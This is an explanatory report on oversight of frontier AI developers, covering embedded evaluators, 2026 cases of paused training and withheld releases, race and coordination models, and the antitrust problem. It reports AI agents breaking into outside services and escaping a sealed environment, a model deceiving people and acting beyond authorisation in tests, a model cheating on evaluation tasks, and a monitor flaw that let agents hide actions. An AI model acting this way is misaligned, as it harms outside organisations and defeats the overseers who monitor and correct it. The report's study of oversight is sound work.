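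| Can evaluators disclose the removals? | Yes, and they can say whether they think them justified | No | They can explain how the removals affect their conclusions |

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says they have nothing like an employee's access. They can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Above all, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

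OpenAI says the terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard yet for such work. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying. But bank examiners also see information that competitors want, and the United States makes it a crime for examiners to disclose it. A similar law for AI evaluators would remove much of the excuse for keeping them out of the company's Slack.

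Anthropic's terms are clearly better, but six people is a small team for a company of its size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said the comparison with banks was unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They also have no power to stop a model, so somebody else has to act on what they report. Some proposed laws would go further by having the state license auditors.

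### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of a certifier depending on the firm it was checking. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. American law allows this, partly because the FAA has never had enough engineers to inspect everything. These employees stayed on Boeing's payroll and worked for Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure, according to a later investigation by the House transportation committee.

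The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the result, and neither did the Boeing employees who knew about it and were supposed to represent the agency. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manuals didn't know about the change.

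After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. The FAA had certified the aircraft without important evidence, and it was slow to use its power to refuse even after it had better evidence.

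Delegation had worked well enough for decades, during which American air travel became extremely safe. Frontier AI would be hard to check without delegation, because many of the people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it. But an outside evaluator needs a way to find out what those people would prefer not to disclose.

Money can make an evaluator dependent on the lab it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before it brought in METR. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab with which they have other significant business. Accenture has more to lose from a damning report than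 METR does, though it may still do an honest job.

METR isn't paid for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access. The FAA similarly relied on Boeing for information, though Boeing didn't fund it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR said its conclusions hadn't changed as a result of OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

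An evaluator's reluctance to report bad news can do as much damage as a poor test. The first test catches 80% of dangerous models. If the evaluator withheld half of the failures for fear of losing access, about 6.6% of the models that appeared to pass would be dangerous, almost as many as when models recognise the test. A right to publish helps, but a company that dislikes a report can still decline to invite the evaluators back. They would be safer with a fixed term of several years that the company couldn't cut short because of their findings.

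## What happened when developers held models back

In February 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It based this decision on much weaker evidence than evaluators now collect. It published a small version first, then larger ones in stages, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Six months into the nine-month delay, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

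Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT's launch started one anyway, and Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences" but also set the company's culture.

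Both companies held models back much more often in 2026, and for the first time they interrupted training as well as releases.

### Access for a chosen few

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and other organisations. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix the flaws in it first. It planned to develop better safeguards before making models of that strength widely available. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require this, because the company had dropped cyber operations from it in February.

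OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a similar reason, but it had a written threshold to apply. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. From then on, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in everyday work by staff. It had previously required this only in reinforcement learning and evaluations. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after that conclusion. Wider access was due within days, so the lasting restriction was on Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

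Restricting access costs a company much less than stopping work. It still has paying customers, and its own staff can keep using the model.

### OpenAI's summer

On 20 July OpenAI said it had shut off its staff's access to a model built for long-running tasks because the model had failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. A day later it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into four other services.

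OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time after the incident, though people usually call it a two-week pause. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run didn't start until 28 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI announced the breach. On 18 August, a significant number of other workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

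Meanwhile, smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

The summer pause exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Before agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company had concentrated on monitoring internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work, and had not monitored every run that used tools. A company that stops only the work it already considers dangerous could easily miss the next incident too.

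### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Around the same time, the company disclosed that agents had visited government websites without permission. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the pause to those visits, but OpenAI later attributed it to the research model. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision entirely to OpenAI.

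The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how the company had set up its own systems, and some of these let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes. Still, this is the clearest case of a developer using a delay to find and repair specific weaknesses. One was in a widely used compression tool, so the search also protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

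OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Its statement of 18 November dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). By 30 November, the company was describing the pause as a past event in an essay summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public promise could have thought the models were still idle.

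The summer repairs also look insufficient in hindsight. On 18 August, OpenAI described new network controls that it was still installing. They were designed so that one compromised system wouldn't be enough to let a model onto the internet. A research model got online 33 days later, and OpenAI decided only after that to train its frontier models without any live internet access.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed some of the other repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found during their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations hadn't verified this.

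### The Astra that never launched

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model deceived people more than its predecessor had and was more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The company held the model back on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and OpenAI then confirmed it.

Press accounts disagree about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. NPR called it a delay, while Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given up on releasing the model. OpenAI's November statement described it as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. But on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas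 demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Businesses waiting for GPT-6.1 therefore got a newer model two and a half to seven weeks after they had expected GPT-6.1.

This is the best recent example of pre-release tests changing a decision. OpenAI had a launch planned, saw bad results and didn't launch. But its second training pause was still under way, and the Hugging Face incident was only two months old. A launch that went wrong would have been exceptionally embarrassing, so the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a year without such problems if a competitor were about to overtake it.

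### Anthropic before and after its listing

Nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic therefore learned of them too late to stop them.

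The company tightened its rules for testing and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, Exame reported. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks over the summer. Like OpenAI, it stopped the kind of activity that had caused the problem and continued most other work.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It was also setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had begun assessing major algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training, according to Mathur.

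Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has not published a test for whether that progress is sufficient. The company has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, but he gave no figure.

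Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but less than a quarter of the six to 12 months by which he thinks American models usually lead Chinese ones. So Anthropic might lose its place among American developers through a delay of this length, but the delay wouldn't by itself bring Chinese developers level with them.

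Anthropic could also afford to wait, because its stock market listing had raised $81 billion 11 days earlier. Some of the work it describes, such as building new computing clusters, might have taken until January anyway, so an outsider can't easily tell whether safety caused the delay. The transfer of more than 100 people is better evidence that it did, because they would otherwise have been making models more capable.

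### The models that came out anyway

Neither company stopped releasing models for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run. Three days after that release began, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution". On 22 November, five days after the GPT-6.2 release, he proposed limits for the whole industry.

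Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. According to KTVU, the disclosure followed enquiries from the Wall Street Journal. Twelve days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first of a new series, with access restricted at first. A similar incident had led OpenAI to stop training for two weeks.

Meta disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company during testing. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He used the delay to argue that individual companies could handle such problems without an industry-wide slowdown.

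There is a good argument for releasing on schedule, since a model that passes its tests can do a lot of good, and stopping everything after each incident would deprive people of that benefit and achieve little. Even a model that never reaches the public can be useful. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that volunteers verified the proof by computer. Exame also notes that a correct proof doesn't show whether the model is safe for other work.

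### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Decider | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | OpenAI | Release of larger versions | Release of smaller ones | 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse | Others copied the model after 6 months |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Doubts about safety | Anthropic | Release | Development | About 6 months | Unclear | "Real commercial consequences" |
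| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding security flaws | Anthropic | General release | Use by selected organisations | Open-ended | Better safeguards | Money or goodwill, according to Amodei |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July | Failures that tests had missed | OpenAI | Staff access | Work with other models | Unclear | New tests and monitoring | Unclear |
| OpenAI after Hugging Face, July–August | The break-in, and signs that Astra was Critical | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, and the largest planned run | Smaller runs and customer products | 2 weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | "Great cost and delays", no figure |
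| Anthropic after its break-ins, summer | Three break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Some tests with internet access, and riskier training environments | Most other work | Several weeks | Stricter rules for tests | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical cyber rating | OpenAI | Immediate general access, and the strongest cyber abilities | Use by selected organisations | Days for the model, open-ended for the cyber abilities | Unclear | Unclear |
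| Muse, by September | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Launch | Meta's other models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A research model got online | OpenAI | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Products already on sale | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More deception and unauthorised action in tests | OpenAI | October release | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 replaced it on 17 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety criteria | Unclear |
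| Anthropic's pretraining, November | No incident | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | More than 100 staff moved to safety work |
| Anthropic's general releases, November | Misuse detection below the standard it wanted | Anthropic | Some frontier releases | Models already on sale | Open-ended | Better detection and prevention | "Costly delays", no figure |

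In every row, the developer made the decision. Only the two rows that mention Astra's Critical rating involve a capability threshold the company had written down in advance. In the others, people responded to an incident, a bad test result or a general worry. Written rules may have helped them notice the problem but didn't require the stop.

### Before the damage or after it

Of the ten cases from 2026, two, at OpenAI in July and at Anthropic, followed break-ins that had affected outsiders. Two more, involving the long-running model and the research model that got online, followed misbehaviour with no known damage outside the company. In five cases, the developer acted before the model had caused any known harm. Meta's delay is harder to classify because a Muse model had already broken into a company by the time Zuckerberg mentioned the delay.

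Five out of ten is a respectable share, but four of those five only limited a release. When developers interrupted training, they usually did so after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's November delay is an exception, and OpenAI's summer pause is a partial exception because the company was also reacting to early evidence about Astra.

One likely reason is that a company that holds back a release still has a finished model to study, improve and use, whereas stopping a training run idles expensive chips and delays every later model. Another is that releases already have a natural point for people to meet and look at the evidence. A training run continues unless somebody interrupts it, and in July it took an incident for OpenAI's staff to do so.

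None of this proves that the early refusals prevented harm, since GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused no trouble if it had gone on sale in October. The late refusals are easier to judge. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so its monitoring had missed, or at least failed to stop, a great deal of that activity before the company paused anything.

### What an outsider could check

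Customers can see whether a model is available to them, which makes five of the ten cases partly verifiable: Mythos Preview, Astra, Muse, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed releases. They can't see the reason, so a company might keep a model back because it is too expensive to run, then present the decision as caution. The account of GPT-6.1 Astra is more believable than most because journalists reported its poor test results before OpenAI made an announcement.

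The other five cases happened inside the companies, and outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for what happened. When OpenAI pauses a training run, its customers see no change. If a company publicly promised to stop for two weeks, outsiders wouldn't be able to tell if engineers resumed work after three days or moved it to another project.

Embedded evaluators could easily fix much of this. For example, METR's researchers at Anthropic could confirm in January whether the company had really held off on pretraining and whether the transferred staff were doing safety work. OpenAI could ask its evaluators to confirm the dates of any future pause. Its 23 October announcement would have been far more useful if it had come out the day training restarted and an outsider had confirmed it.

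### Whether competitors gained

The GPT-2 case shows that a delay achieves little when others can build the same thing cheaply. Claude's late release is the strongest evidence that a delay can benefit a competitor, because ChatGPT became the best-known product. How much Anthropic lost is uncertain, since it was a small company in 2022 and an earlier Claude might not have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did.

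The evidence is much weaker for 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, but it must have finished most of the work beforehand, so the pause can't explain the launch. The pause also lasted only 11 days, which is short compared with the few months that Amodei thinks separate the leading American companies. The gap between GPT-6.1's planned release and GPT-6.2's release gave competitors a better opportunity, since businesses choosing a model in October had one fewer option. Nobody has shown whether many of them chose Claude or Gemini as a result.

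OpenAI's own pretraining figures give a sense of how much progress continued. They measure how well each model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample of the company's code, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Exame reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz finds little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurements.

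If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI progressed rapidly in a year when it paused twice, for 25 days in total. The figures don't measure how much the pauses slowed it down, because the score covers only pretraining and OpenAI mostly interrupted reinforcement learning. But OpenAI still improved fast enough to stay competitive.

Holding models back for longer would be harder. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame, staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep their strongest models inside the company or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had decided to do either. A model kept inside could still speed up the company's research, while stopping training would give competitors an opening. No developer has yet been willing to give competitors such an opening for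 more than a few weeks.

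## Competition between companies and agreements to hold back together

A company that holds a model back alone bears all the losses from the delay and may achieve little, because a competitor can build a similar model a few months later. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every developer to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could trust the others to follow.

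Anthropic wrote in 2026 that pausing by itself would only change who was in the lead. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

### How a race makes disaster more likely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up to finish first. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

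A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

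Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. The table applies the formulas with *µ* set to 2, so dropping every precaution is worth half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
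| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, but not when capability matters far more than risk-taking for winning the race and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many competitors.

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

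The most capable team wins in all three cases. So the leader may cause a disaster by taking risks to stay ahead, even if no reckless outsider overtakes it. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The percentages are useless as forecasts because the model has one finish line and one winner, while real developers release AI models every few weeks and can learn from failures short of disaster. The model's teams also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements, mergers or more trust between teams could help when a race becomes especially dangerous.

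### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether an agreement would last depends on what a company gains by breaking it. In an example with invented payoffs, two companies each decide whether to hold back or proceed. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both proceed. If only one holds back, it gets 0, and the table gives two possible payoffs for the other, 4 and 2.

| The other company | Holding back gives | Proceeding gives, in the prisoner's dilemma | Proceeding gives, in the stag hunt |
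|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Proceeds | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If proceeding alone gives 4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gets 1 more by proceeding than by holding back, whatever the other does, so both proceed and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Better information doesn't help, because a company that is certain its competitor will hold back still does better by proceeding.

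If proceeding alone gives 2, the companies are in a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Let *q* be the chance that the other company holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*q* on average, and proceeding is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above 50%.

In a stag hunt, neither company wants to cheat, but each may fear that the other will. Verification can reduce that fear. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its competitor will hold back, and outside inspectors raise that estimate to 60%. The expected payoff from holding back rises from 1.2 to 1.8, while the payoff from proceeding rises only from 1.4 to 1.6, so holding back becomes the better choice. A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if named competitors do the same. It helps in a similar way, because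 a company that can check on the others needn't risk holding back alone. Anthropic made an offer of this kind when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

The more competitors that must hold back, the more confident a company needs to be in each of them. If four competitors must all hold back and they decide independently, each has to be more than 84% likely to do so for the chance that all four will to exceed 50%.

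In a prisoner's dilemma, holding back becomes the better choice only if a company that proceeds faces a penalty of more than 1, in fines or lost business. If inspectors would catch only half of the companies that proceed, the penalty has to be more than 2.

Competitors can also punish a company that breaks the agreement by resuming work themselves. Suppose the companies make the same choice every month. A company that breaks the agreement gets 4 in the first month and 1 in the second, a total of 5, while keeping the agreement would have given it 6. The threat deters cheating only if the others notice quickly and a month's head start isn't enough to win for good. Recursive self-improvement could make that head start decisive, which is a good reason to reach an agreement before recursive self-improvement begins.

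Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by proceeding whatever the others do, depends partly on how dangerous they think the next model is. A chief executive who expects a rushed model to ruin the company along with everyone else has little to gain by proceeding alone. Companies' public statements are poor evidence of which situation they are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its competitors to believe that it will hold back if they do. Anthropic's decision in February to make its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors is consistent with either situation.

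### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which several companies would pause if one of them got a bad test result. Felstead describes it as having five steps.

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
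4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, breaks into a replica of a hospital network. If its developer stopped alone, four competitors could overtake it. Under coordinated pausing, the competitors would stop too, so the developer would have much less reason to hide the result or explain it away.

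But a company that has fallen behind might report a doubtful test failure in order to delay the leaders, so an independent party should repeat the test. The developers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a similar model, because too narrow a definition would let a competitor with a slightly different training method carry on, and too broad a definition could let one bad result stop work that has nothing to do with hacking.

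Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a company pause.

| Version | Why a company pauses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore it |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | It may be illegal |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every member's models | It covers only companies that sign |
| Legal requirement | The law | A legislature has to pass it |

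Voluntary pausing could work in a stag hunt if the companies trust each other enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would fail unless public pressure was strong enough to act as a penalty. A contract can include penalties, but it can't bind a company that refuses to sign, so only the law could make a determined holdout pause.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

In his September essay, Amodei proposed to slow progress down without stopping it. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

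- Developers take in embedded evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly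 reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

Embedded evaluators would provide the verification the rest of the plan needs. But OpenAI's evaluators don't check whether the company follows its own safety practices, so a competitor relying on their reports couldn't be sure OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace.

Verification also isn't enough if some companies prefer to cheat. Amodei recognises this in the essay, where he calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

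*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Seventeen days later, on 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

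The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, which fits on one page. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
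- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't commit companies to slowing down or require them to stop when an auditor finds a serious fault. It also has no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would comply. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

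Still, the signatories include Meta, xAI and Google as well as the two companies that had already promised to take in embedded evaluators. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops. If those meetings produce a common test and a common auditor, the companies will have some of what they need for a real agreement, but what they signed in September doesn't make holding back any more attractive.

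### A limit measured by prediction

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed capability limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He expected that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and feared that safety work would fall behind.

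Pachocki wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers give a model real text and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. Over *N* tokens, perplexity is exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*]. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

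OpenAI's published scores are below 1, so they can't be perplexities in this sense. They are probably the cross-entropy loss, the expression inside the exponential. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and GPT-4 about 2.5. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* puts the latest models' scores below 0.8, which would mean perplexities below about 2.2. These differences are small compared with the changes in what the models can do, so a limit would have to be precise.

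Perplexity has an advantage over task-based tests. METR couldn't settle on a score for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks, but a model can't find a shortcut to predicting text it has never seen. Pachocki also argues that perplexity stays meaningful after models have mastered other tests.

Using the test across companies would be harder. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would need to measure the loss per character or per byte. They would also need a secret sample, because a model that had seen the text in training would look more capable than it was. A company close to the limit might prefer to look less capable and could submit a weaker version of its model, so an outside evaluator would have to test the version the company really uses.

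A bigger problem is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models dangerous. According to Under30CEO, Pachocki concedes that it doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and spend the money on reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore not restrict the training most closely connected with the year's break-ins. Pachocki would use other measurements too, but hasn't decided which ones.

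Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman supported the proposal and suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards work promised in the White House Accord. On 30 November, he and Brockman added that the limits should concern how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The developer would bear the burden of proof at each threshold. In support of the limits, they argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

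Altman, Brockman and Pachocki didn't say where the first threshold should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that Altman and Brockman didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A developer could therefore support the whole proposal without having to change its next training run.

OpenAI committed to publishing its progress on perplexity. That should make an agreement easier to verify, but in the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing. Publishing scores without agreeing on a limit could lead a company to hurry when it sees a competitor closing in, so companies need to agree on a limit soon.

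### The antitrust problem

Some of the most effective agreements may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. These normally include agreements to restrict output, and a promise not to train or release models looks very much like one.

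The voluntary version of coordinated pausing raises little legal concern, because a company that pauses on its own hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Felstead thinks the version with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

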